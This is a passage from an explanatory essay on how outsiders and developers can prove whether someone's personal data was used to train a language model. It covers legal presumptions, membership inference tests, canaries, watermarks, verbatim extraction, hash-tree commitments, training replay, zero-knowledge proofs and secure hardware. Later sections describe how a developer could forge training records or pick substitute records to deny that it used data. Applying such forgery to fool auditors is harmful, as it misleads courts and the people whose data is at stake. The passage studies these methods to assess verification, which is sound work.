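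Szpunar was deciding which questions the court should answer, so his opinion isn't a ruling on who bears the burden of proof at a trial, and the judges may disagree with him. But the case suggests a limit to the French presumption. An answer based on an article would make it plausible that Google's chatbot had used the article, and the bill covers deploying a system as well as developing it. The same answer would be weak evidence of training, because retrieval explains it just as well. Like Company would need other evidence, such as a dataset known to contain its website.

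### Whether a presumption would suit private data

A publisher can show a judge an article alongside a model's output, but people with a claim about private data often have much less to show. The nurse may still have her old chats, but Daniel has no copy of the one about him. A model is also unlikely to repeat a conversation that appeared only once in its training data. If it did produce his email address, it might have constructed the address from his name. A presumption that depended on a model's output would therefore help few people, and might help some whose data the developer never used.

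A company's own records would be a better trigger for disputes about chats. With the company's public summary and proof that she had left training on, the nurse could show more easily than many authors that the company had plausibly used her material. But the company would probably reply that the setting allowed this.

Her case would be more important if she had opted out and suspected the company had ignored her choice, but she might have no clue to offer. A rule like the one for consent in Article 7(1) would suit this case better than the French bill. Once she showed that she had an account and had opted out, the company would have to produce its record of her setting and evidence that it had left her chats out of training. If it had kept neither, it would lose. She wouldn't have to find her words in a model's output, and the company would need to keep only the kind of records it already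 needs to honour opt-outs.

Personal data from the web is harder to fit into any such rule. The village dentist could point to the forum post about her if it was still online, but she would have to show the court and the developer her neighbours' remarks about her cancer treatment. If the forum had closed, she might have no copy. A law that protected her would also have to cover people described in text they didn't write, which copyright doesn't do.

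Mass litigation could be an even bigger problem for personal data than for published works, because a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and the same clue might apply to most of them. European law offers some protection, because the EU's top court held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must also prove that the breach harmed her, and a presumption of use wouldn't prove that.

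A presumption would be easier to justify if it led to a remedy that places little burden on the developer, such as keeping someone's details out of later models, than if it led to large payments or the deletion of a model. OpenAI agreed to a remedy of this kind in the Dutch case, without any proof of use.

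## Whether an outsider can prove that data was used

The nurse wouldn't need a presumption if she could prove from a model's behaviour that its developer had trained it on her résumé. Researchers have tried to provide such proof with membership inference. A tester gives the model a record, such as a web page or a chat, and looks for signs that the model was trained on it. The tests pick up a real signal, but for a single page it is usually too weak to support an accusation.

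### What the tests measure

A model tends to be a little more confident about text it has trained on. To measure this confidence, the tester takes a text *x* of ℓ tokens and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model *f* gives them:

$$s(f, x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The closer the score is to zero, the more confident the model. But a score near zero doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on the text, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. The tester also has to know what the score would have been if the developer had left the text out of the training data.

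Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, treat this as a choice between two hypotheses. They imagine that a developer has already collected the nurse's résumé and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training:

- *H*₀: the developer trained the model without the résumé.
- *H*₁: the developer trained the model with the résumé.

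The tester tries to show that the model's score would be very unusual if *H*₀ were true.

One of the strongest tests, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), estimates what is usual by brute force. The tester trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and notes the score that each gives it. The tester then works out how likely the target model's score *s* would be in each group:

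$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

If the score is four times as likely among models that trained on the résumé as among models that did not, the ratio is 4. The test flags the record if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false accusations but misses more records that the developer did use.

### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a test flags 5% of the records that a developer used and 1% of those it didn't. A false positive rate of 1% sounds reassuring. But if 1,000 people claim that the developer used their pages and one in ten is right, the test flags 5 of the 100 true claims and 9 of the 900 false ones. Only 5 of the 14 flagged claims, about 36%, are true. In general,

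$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where π is the share of claims that are true, TPR is the share of used records that the test flags, and FPR is the false positive rate. If only one claim in a hundred is true, precision falls to about 5%. If other evidence already makes the claim as likely as not, for example because the developer used a crawl that contains the page, a positive result raises the probability to 83%. The same test can therefore be useful support for a good case and nearly worthless as the only evidence.

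Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured the test's precision, meaning the share of flagged records that were in the training data, on models that classify images and shopping records. Earlier studies had often set the threshold for flagging a record with the target model's own training data, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and colleagues set it using only reference models and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On one group of image models trained with standard measures against overconfidence, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely. Precision averaged 91% if one record in ten was in the training data and 67% if one in a hundred was. The test also found only about 0.2% of the records the models had trained on.

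### Why outsiders can't measure the false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than high error rates. They argue that membership inference can't prove anything about a commercial model, because an outsider has no way to find out what the false positive rate is. For the nurse's résumé, it is the probability that the test would flag the résumé if the developer had trained the model without it:

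$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}[\text{the test flags } x]$$

Here *D* ∖ {*x*} is the training data without the résumé. To measure this rate, the tester would have to train the same model many times on that data and count how often the test flagged the résumé anyway. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and couldn't afford to repeat the training. The developer can always reply that its model would have behaved the same way without her résumé.

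A tester could instead run the test on other people's résumés that the developer certainly didn't use and count the false alarms, but this can give the wrong false positive rate for the nurse's résumé. Her rate depends on how often models trained without her résumé would still give it a high score, and testing other résumés on one model doesn't measure that. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without her résumé would happen to give it a high score, but none would do so for the other résumés. The tester would measure a false positive rate of 0%, while the true rate for her résumé would be 50%.

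This is a strong argument against calling a positive result proof, but a weaker one for ignoring the result altogether, since civil courts weigh plenty of evidence with unknown error rates. It also doesn't apply to fully open models, which anyone with enough computers can retrain. But the nurse doesn't need a statistical test for those models, because she can search the published data for her name.

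### Misleading comparisons

Suitable unused texts are also hard to find. Researchers often chose texts that were newer than the model, since it couldn't have trained on them. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several collections built this way. WikiMIA, for example, pairs Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A model whose training data ended before February 2023 assigns low probability to an article about the Chinese balloon that crossed North America that month, so the article gets a low score. A test that compares this score with an older article's may only be detecting which text is newer.

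This mistake made the tests look much better than they were. Researchers usually summarise a test with its AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen used record above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* that studies that separated texts by date found AUCs of about 0.8. On several collections separated this way, simple programs that didn't use the model did even better, because old and new texts differ so much. Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched used and unused texts and found that the tests' AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

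A tester can reduce the difference by choosing texts from just before and just after the training data's cutoff date. But that date may be inaccurate, and the developer may have copied a particular site a year earlier. The method also can't show whether a much older text, such as a résumé from 2016, was used.

Another suggestion is to compare a published text with drafts that the writer kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne". Similarly, if the nurse's hospital has a web page about her, a model might predict the text of her résumé well without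 having trained on it.

### Confusing a record with its neighbours

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests for whether a picture was used to train an image model often flag unused pictures that resemble those used in training. The false positive rate on these similar pictures was up to several thousand times the rate on the dataset as a whole.

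Rezaei and Liu describe how a company could exploit this at a trial. An investigator gives the judge a list of private pictures that the test flagged, with a low false positive rate measured on ordinary pictures. The company then produces new pictures that resemble those on the list and that everyone agrees it never used. The test flags many of them too, and the judge dismisses the case. Rezaei and Liu compare this to DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant ethnic group because some genetic variants are more common in certain groups. By the same logic, an investigator should measure the false positive rate for the nurse's résumé on the résumés of nurses with similar careers.

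A similar effect occurs in language models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) added several thousand documents to a model's training data, with most of the text coming from scientific papers on arXiv. The model then gave higher scores to other arXiv papers outside its training data, by an average of 0.042 per token. Training on a given paper once added only 0.023 more. A tester who ignored the general rise could easily mistake it for evidence that the model was trained on a particular paper.

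### Results on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared texts from a model's training data with texts held out from the same collection, which removes most of the difference in dates. Most of the tests did little better than guessing. But these tests were fairly weak, because training even one reference language model is expensive, so it was unclear whether a stronger test would succeed.

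Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to about one billion parameters each, to run LiRA properly. When models were trained on an ordinary amount of data in a single pass, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 depending on the model. More passes made the records easier to detect. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

They also checked whether the test gave consistent answers about individual records. They trained 127 models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the data. At a false positive rate of 2%, the test's answers across the 127 models were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips for about 18% of the records used in training. If the nurse's résumé were one of these, a correct accusation would be mostly luck.

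Shi and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and matched the texts used in training with unused texts on features such as date and vocabulary. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Collections of maths problems were much easier to detect than other text, so the average probably overstates how well the tests would work on a personal web page.

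Banaei and colleagues came closest to giving a tester the missing model that Zhang and colleagues describe. Ai2 had published its Olmo 2 1B model along with the training data and the order in which the data was used. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training with about 0.1% of the text changed. They randomly chose one document to add from each of 7,814 pairs, matched for similar sources, lengths and difficulty. Ai2's original model could then serve as a nearly identical model trained without any of the added documents.

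Training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of the pairs, the added document gained more than its partner. The effect was clear, but documents varied so much that it rarely showed whether a particular document had been used. With the twin as a reference model, the AUC was 0.77, and the test caught only 3.8% of the added documents at a false positive rate of 1%. If one tested document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would have been false alarms. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.57.

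Some documents were easier to detect. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52% of the short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Repetition also made documents easier to detect. The test caught about 6% of arXiv papers added once, 41% of those added four times and 79% of those added eight times, although the higher figures each come from only about 100 pairs.

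These results are discouraging for the nurse. Her résumé was probably on only one web page, and the developer may have removed any copies. She would need access to the probabilities the model gives each token, which chatbots don't normally show, and a reference model close to the developer's. She would also need the text in the form the developer used. When Banaei and colleagues trained on one version of a paper and tested with text extracted from its PDF, only about 35% of the effect remained. A file on her laptop may differ as much from what a crawler copied in 2016.

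### Planting a random string

A person who plans ahead can use a canary, which removes the need for a comparison model trained without her data. She lists 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of her web page. After the developer releases a model, she ranks all 1,000 strings by the score the model gives them.

If the developer didn't train on her page, the model has no connection to the lottery. It will rank some string first, but the chance that this is the one she picked is 1 in 1,000. More generally, the chance that her string is among the top *k* of *N* is

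$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

This holds even for a badly trained model with odd preferences, because the lottery makes the result random. She doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues say that she must choose the string at random and that it must not influence anything else on the web, so it should be meaningless and unlikely to attract a human reader. She should also deposit the full list with someone else beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could accuse her of choosing the other 999 strings afterwards to make hers come first.

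A canary test has a known false positive rate, but it can miss data that was used. A string that appears only once leaves a weak trace, and a filter for passwords may well mask the string. False positives also become a problem when many people make claims. If 10,000 people each planted a canary and the developer used none of their pages, about ten would still find their string ranked first by chance.

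The nurse can't add a canary to a résumé that a crawler copied years ago. She could put one in a new chat, but to test it later she would need the model's probabilities for all 1,000 strings. For now, this method is more realistic for a newspaper that adds a random number to each article.

### Watermarking text

A watermark spreads a hidden signal through ordinary writing. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then uses green words slightly more often when it writes or rewrites a text. Readers don't notice, but a model that trains on enough of this text may also start to use green words more often. The owner of the key can check for this by counting the green words in the model's output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens where about 9 would be normal. The probability of this by chance is roughly 7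 in 100 trillion.

They cite research in which this kind of test worked when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. That dataset was small, and 5% of a ten-trillion-token dataset would be 500 billion tokens. The method therefore suits a publisher or company that suspects its documents made up most of the data a developer used to fine-tune a model. The nurse's résumé is far too short for this test, and she would have had to let software choose some of its words before she published it.

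### Testing many documents at once

A faint signal becomes much clearer when a tester averages it over many documents. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the added document gained 0.0221 per token more than its partner on average, and this difference had a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs. The ratio of the two, *d*, is about 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester needs about

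$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2 \approx 12.2$$

pairs, or 13 when rounded up. The numbers 1.64 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A judge might want a much lower false alarm rate. For 0.1%, the same formula gives 31 pairs, which is still a modest number for a newspaper or a prolific blogger.

The number depends heavily on the reference model:

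| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's public model from before this stage of training | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.77 | 13 |

Only the public model resembles what an outsider might have, and most companies don't publish models from halfway through training.

The comparison documents matter just as much. Banaei and colleagues used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 arXiv papers that the model had not been trained on. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly concluded that the papers were in the training data. Testing more papers doesn't correct this kind of error, because every paper shares it.

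This method could suit a forum that holds thousands of users' posts, but the nurse wrote only one résumé. She might have enough chats, and a group of users could design a sound experiment. Each volunteer would write pairs of similar conversations and flip a coin to decide which one of each pair to send to a chatbot with training switched off. If a later model tended to assign higher probabilities to the conversations they had sent, that would be good evidence that the company had ignored their choice. But to get those probabilities, and probably a close reference model too, they would need the company's help or a court order.

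### Getting the text back out

Verbatim extraction doesn't require any preparation. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage that wasn't in the prompt, coincidence is hardly a credible explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on the chance of a false alarm:

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible outputs}}$$

For example, the nurse might ask for her phone number in fifty different ways. If seven of its digits are unpredictable, there are ten million possibilities, and the chance that one of fifty guesses is right is about 1 in 200,000. The formula applies when the possible answers are about equally likely, which is a reasonable assumption for digits but not for an email address made from her name. She also has to count every prompt she tried, including those that failed.

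Even a correct phone number might have come from a staff directory. To prove that the developer used her résumé, she would need to extract a passage that appeared nowhere else.

An outsider can try to extract her data with an ordinary chatbot, which makes extraction the most accessible method, but it will probably fail for a page that the model saw only once. She can't use a membership test to predict whether extraction will work. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily their test detected a record and whether they could extract it.

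Courts have been more receptive to text extracted from a model than to statistical evidence. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which represents German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. The judgment was open to appeal. Because the case concerned memorization, it doesn't establish that a court would accept a membership test on text the model can't reproduce. The American lawsuits that Zhang and colleagues discuss also relied mainly on output that matched the plaintiffs' works.

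Regulators can also use extraction to assess whether a model is anonymous. Under the EDPB's test, a leak of personal data counts against anonymity even if nobody can prove which page caused it.

### Asking the model

The nurse's easiest option is to ask the chatbot whether it trained on her résumé, but the answer isn't evidence either way. A model has no list of its training documents. Its answer may reflect web pages about AI or replies the developer taught it in post-training. A leading question might get a "yes" where a more neutral one would get a "no". She can see the problem by asking about a résumé she has just invented. A "yes" would be false, and a "no" would not make the answer about her real résumé any more reliable.

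Accurate details about her career would be stronger evidence, but the chatbot may have found them through a web search, in a saved note or earlier in the conversation. They may also come from other people's pages. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model could do this after training on Wikipedia articles about the books but not the books themselves.

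A private chat is a better test, since its contents may exist nowhere else. Suppose she turns off search and saved notes, opens a new account and asks about Daniel without mentioning the drinking. If the chatbot then repeats several unusual sentences from her old conversation, she has strong evidence that the company trained on that conversation, whatever answer the chatbot gives about its training.

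## Whether a developer can prove that data was not used

A developer that never used someone's data can have as much trouble proving it as the nurse has proving that data was used. On 21 January 2025, Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn in a federal court in California on behalf of its paying customers, alleging that it had shared their private messages with third parties to train AI. He also alleged that LinkedIn had revealed the sharing in a privacy policy update the previous September and had admitted that a new opt-out setting wouldn't affect earlier training (Carrier Management, 2025). He dropped all his claims nine days after filing the suit (Top Class Actions, 2025).

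The plaintiff's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, said LinkedIn "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages" for training. Sarah Wight, a vice president at LinkedIn, called the suit baseless and wrote, "We never did that" (PYMNTS's *LinkedIn AI Training Data Lawsuit Dismissed*). Neither described the evidence in the statements the press quoted. It might have been a list of datasets, a set of access logs or an engineer's explanation, and the case ended before a judge could assess it.

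The withdrawal is still decent evidence for LinkedIn, because a lawyer who had good reason to doubt the company dropped the case. But the public can't check his judgement, and he spoke only about private messages. He remained critical of AI companies in general for "often feeding user data first and asking questions later", according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn User Withdraws Privacy Suit Over Messages*.

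LinkedIn's claim was also fairly easy to prove, because it stores its users' private messages in its own systems and could check whether any training program had read them. It would be harder to prove that the nurse's résumé was not used, because it was on the open web and could have reached a model by many routes.

### Why absence is hard to prove

A developer that wants to show it never used the résumé has to account for every dataset and every stage of training. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers' claims about their data were usually general and impossible to verify, especially for fine-tuning and later stages. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a dishonest company that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on a dataset it declares. The company could let anyone search the declared dataset, and they wouldn't find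 the résumé even if it was in the scraped data.

The developer also has to decide what counts as the résumé. A search for exact matches would miss a copy with one corrected typing error. A search for partial matches could find it, for example by splitting a 200-word résumé into its 193 overlapping runs of eight words. Changing one word affects at most eight of these runs, so at least 185 would still match. But a thorough paraphrase might share no run of eight words with the original, and a search loose enough to find it would also match the résumés of other nurses.

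Other people's pages cause a similar problem. If the nurse's hospital quoted two sentences from her résumé in a newsletter, a developer could remove her website and still train on those sentences. The training data could also include synthetic text, such as a short biography that an earlier model generated from her résumé. The biography would contain facts about her even if the résumé were absent.

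A model can inherit personal data from another model. A small company might fine-tune an open model on 5,000 legal documents and check by hand that none of them mentions a particular woman. If the open model had already memorized her phone number, the company's model may still produce it.

### Searching the data and committing to it

The simplest way for a developer to try to prove that data was not used is to search its stored data, as OpenAI did for an email address in the Dutch complaint. This is also the weakest evidence, because it relies on the developer's own report. Even if a regulator supervised the search, the developer could have deleted the data beforehand.

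A commitment prevents such later changes. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called its fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of its whole dataset before training, it can't later swap in a cleaner dataset without anyone noticing.

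Developers can build the fingerprint as a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the double bar joins two strings. The software repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. A change to any record changes the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests publishing the root in a log that allows new entries but no edits, which would also give the root a reliable date.

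The tree also lets the developer prove, with little computation, that a record is in the dataset without showing anyone the other records. The developer supplies the record's hash and the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the root from these. If the result matches the published root, the record was in the dataset.

### Proving that a record is missing

A developer that first sorts the records by their hashes can use the same tree to prove that a record is absent. Suppose, for simplicity, that hashes are numbers below 100 and the sorted list begins 12, 27, 41, 58. The nurse's résumé has the hash 33. The developer proves that 27 is in second place and 41 in third. Since 33 would have to come between them, the résumé isn't in the dataset.

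The proof stays small even for an enormous dataset, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. Ten billion records need

$$\lceil \log_2 10^{10} \rceil = 34$$

levels, so checking each of the two neighbours takes about 34 hashing steps. With hashes of 32 bytes, each path comes to about one kilobyte. A phone could check both in a fraction of a second.

The proof works only if the developer sorted the whole list. Otherwise, the developer could hide the résumé's hash in the wrong place, far from 27 and 41. An auditor could rule this out by checking the order of the full list once. Alternatively, the developer could use a sparse Merkle tree, which reserves a fixed place for every possible hash, and would then only have to show that the résumé's place is empty. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) uses these trees in clinical research to prove both inclusion and exclusion.

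A more serious limit is that the proof covers only the exact text. If the crawler saved the résumé with an extra line break, its hash would no longer be 33. The developer could reduce this problem by removing formatting before hashing and by committing to short passages as well as whole pages. For a dataset of ten trillion words, a list of every 50-word run would have about ten trillion entries. The hashes alone would take up about 320 terabytes, but each path would grow only from 34 steps to 44. The developer could then prove that no 50-word run from the résumé was in the dataset, but could not rule out paraphrases.

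The tree also does not prove which data the model learned from, because a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes such commitments, acknowledges that they protect the integrity of records but do not prove that the training computation was correct.

### Replaying parts of the training

To connect a dataset to a model, a verifier can repeat some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for this:

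1. Before training, the developer hashes every record and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says it used just before.
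4. The verifier retrains the model between some of the checkpoints and compares the results.

The third step works because a model fits a text best just after training on it. In the researchers' experiments, this effect was clear enough to expose invented checkpoints. They could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. Their tests used 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining in the fourth step.

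The researchers ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested open models with up to one billion parameters. Retraining revealed undeclared data when it made up 5% of a segment and came from a different source. But they warn that the procedure can miss small additions and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. A single résumé is a very small addition, so the procedure could miss that too. The procedure also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the model learns from attempts it generates during training, and nobody can commit to that data in advance.

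*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a more continuous record. At every training step, it fingerprints the model's parameters and the data and adds the results to a signed chain. It then replays a random sample of the steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

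Replaying 1% of the steps was enough to detect, with near certainty, undeclared data in the amounts that an attacker would need to poison a model. The arithmetic is much less favourable for one person's page. If undeclared data affects *k* steps, and replaying an affected step always exposes it, the chance of catching the developer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^k$$

If a verifier replays a random 1% of the training steps, the chance of including at least one affected step is about 99.3% when the data affected 500 steps, but only 1% for a résumé used in a single step. The verifier could replay every step, but would need as much computing as the developer.

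Both methods also require trust. In Choi and colleagues' method, the verifier sees all the training data and the model, which few companies would accept. Liu and Sharma's system can hide the data from the public, but it can certify that a record was left out only if the verifier has access to the data. It also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate this program.

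### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement would be that a particular procedure, applied to the dataset with a published root, produced a particular model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a system for models made of decision trees. It requires that an honest developer can produce a valid proof, that a dishonest one cannot, and that the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond their commitments.

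Combined with a sorted hash tree, this would let the nurse check that the exact text of her résumé was missing from the dataset and that the model was trained on that dataset, without the developer having to show her anyone else's data.

The difficulty is cost, because the developer has to translate every calculation in training into a form that it can prove. Published systems have reached these sizes:

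| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Training steps | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Training steps | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA | Fine-tuning steps | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

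*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for ZKAudit and Kaizen. At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps one after another would take about 2.8 years for a model roughly a thousand times smaller than many that run on a laptop.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handled much larger models by proving only a limited kind of fine-tuning, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each step in their tests used a single example. At the slowest speed in those tests, proofs for 10,000 steps would take about 93 days on one processor, though several processors could share the work. Checking each step's proof took less than four seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, for a similar type of fine-tuning. Such proofs could suit a hospital that fine-tunes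 a model on a few thousand documents, but they can't show what the model learned before the hospital received it.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each training step. In their method, the developer first commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gives it. This could help the nurse, because she could get a trustworthy score for her résumé without access to the model. But she couldn't tell from the score alone whether the developer had used the résumé, which is the usual problem with membership inference.

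Proofs for the largest models may come sooner than these figures suggest. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware takes less computation than a mathematical proof, but it requires trust in a chip. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program and signs a statement about it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

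For training, the protected program would read the dataset, check it against the published root, train the model and hash the result. The signed statement would link the dataset, the starting parameters, the program and the finished model. The chip performs the ordinary training calculations, so this should add far less work than a zero-knowledge proof.

The guarantee depends on the chip's security. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas, and a developer has its processors in its own building, where it can tamper with them. A large training run also uses thousands of processors, and the statement has to cover all of them and the connections between them. A chip can attest only to what it processed, so if the developer loads a model that it trained elsewhere, the statement will correctly describe the data used since then but won't cover the data used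 in the earlier training.

### Forged training records

A developer that made no commitment before training might later offer a record of the training, with checkpoints and the data used between them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that such a record can look right even when it is false. The paper calls this kind of record a proof of repudiation, because a developer could use it to deny a correct accusation that it trained on particular data.

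Each training step applies the average of the changes computed from a batch of records, so different batches can have nearly the same effect. Suppose four records would change a parameter by 2, 5, 1 and 4, an average of 3. To hide the second record, the developer can replace it with one that would change the parameter by 4.9. The average becomes 2.975, and a verifier who repeats the step gets almost the same model.

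Real models have millions of parameters, so the developer has to search for a good substitute. Kong and colleagues drew 200 candidate batches without the disputed record and chose the batch *B′* whose average gradient was closest to that of the real batch *B*:

$$\min_{B'} \left\lVert \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x \in B'} \nabla \ell(x;\theta) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(x;\theta) \right\rVert$$

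Here *b* is the number of records in a batch, θ is the model's parameters and ℓ is the error that training is meant to reduce. They repeated this for each step that had used the record. They counted a forgery as valid if the resulting model was close to the original and membership tests gave the same results for both. By this standard, they could forge records for at least 98.8% of the images in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a collection of small photographs. The attack fails for very unusual records, because nothing else in the data has a similar effect.

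Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether a careful verifier would accept these forgeries. Repeating an honest training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because processors add numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently. A forgery is convincing only if its error is no larger than this noise. When they replaced whole batches, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the noise, so a verifier could easily detect the forgery.

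Hiding a single record may be easier than the average results suggest, because replacing one record in a batch of 100 changes the batch's average much less than replacing them all. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that makes training faster, the error from replacing one record was sometimes about as large as the noise and sometimes ten times larger. Developers commonly train large language models in this format and use large batches. The batches in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment held 491,520 tokens, enough for several hundred résumés. However, Suliman and colleagues tested models with no more than 5.7 million parameters, and a forger would have to succeed every time the record appeared.

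The verifier also has to decide how much error to allow. In one of the tests, repeating the training on a different type of processor produced errors of about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who had measured only the noise on their own processor might set a limit of 10⁻⁸ and would then reject an honest developer. Other researchers want verifiers to accept no error, since the same software on the same hardware can reproduce a result exactly. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that this is possible with the right settings, but a verifier often won't have the original hardware.

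A commitment made before training is a better defence than a strict limit. In Choi and colleagues' procedure, the hashes of all the records determine the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later claims the résumé was never in the dataset, removing its hash from the list changes the seed. The saved checkpoints then no longer match the seed, and the developer can't fix this by replacing a few batches.

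Even if a developer proved that it did every calculation correctly, it could deliberately choose permitted records that have nearly the same effect on the model as a deleted one. Its claim to have trained without the deleted record would be true, but the model would keep most of what it had learned from that record. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known versions of this attack.

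### What a developer could certify

The methods support different claims, and a developer should say which one it is making:

| Method | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching stored data | "We found no match in these files" | Whether the model learned from other files |
| Sorted hash tree | "This exact text was not in this dataset" | Reworded copies and undeclared datasets |
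| Replaying some training steps | "The declared data explain most of the training" | Small additions, such as one page |
| Zero-knowledge proof | "This dataset turned that starting model into this one" | What the starting model had learned |
| Secure hardware | The same claim, if the chips are sound | Tampering, and what the starting model had learned |

A proof that begins with random parameters would rule out an inherited model, though the dataset could still contain text that another model wrote.

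None of these methods can prove that a developer used nothing about the nurse. That would require a complete list of the texts that concern her, and no such list exists. For example, a hash tree can prove that the exact post about the village dentist is absent, but only if someone already has a copy of it, and it can't rule out other sentences from which a neighbour would recognise her.

Claims about where the data came from are more promising. A developer could label each conversation with the account it came from and the training setting at the time, and include these labels in the commitment. An auditor or a zero-knowledge proof could then confirm that every conversation in the dataset came from an account with training switched on. The nurse wouldn't need to submit her old chats, and a developer facing a presumption of use could give a court more evidence than its own assurance. The auditor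 would still have to check that the labels were correct when the developer attached them.

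## Whether checking training data exposes other people

An auditor may have to open a chat to confirm that it came from an account with training switched on. If the chat is the nurse's, the auditor will read about Daniel's drinking.

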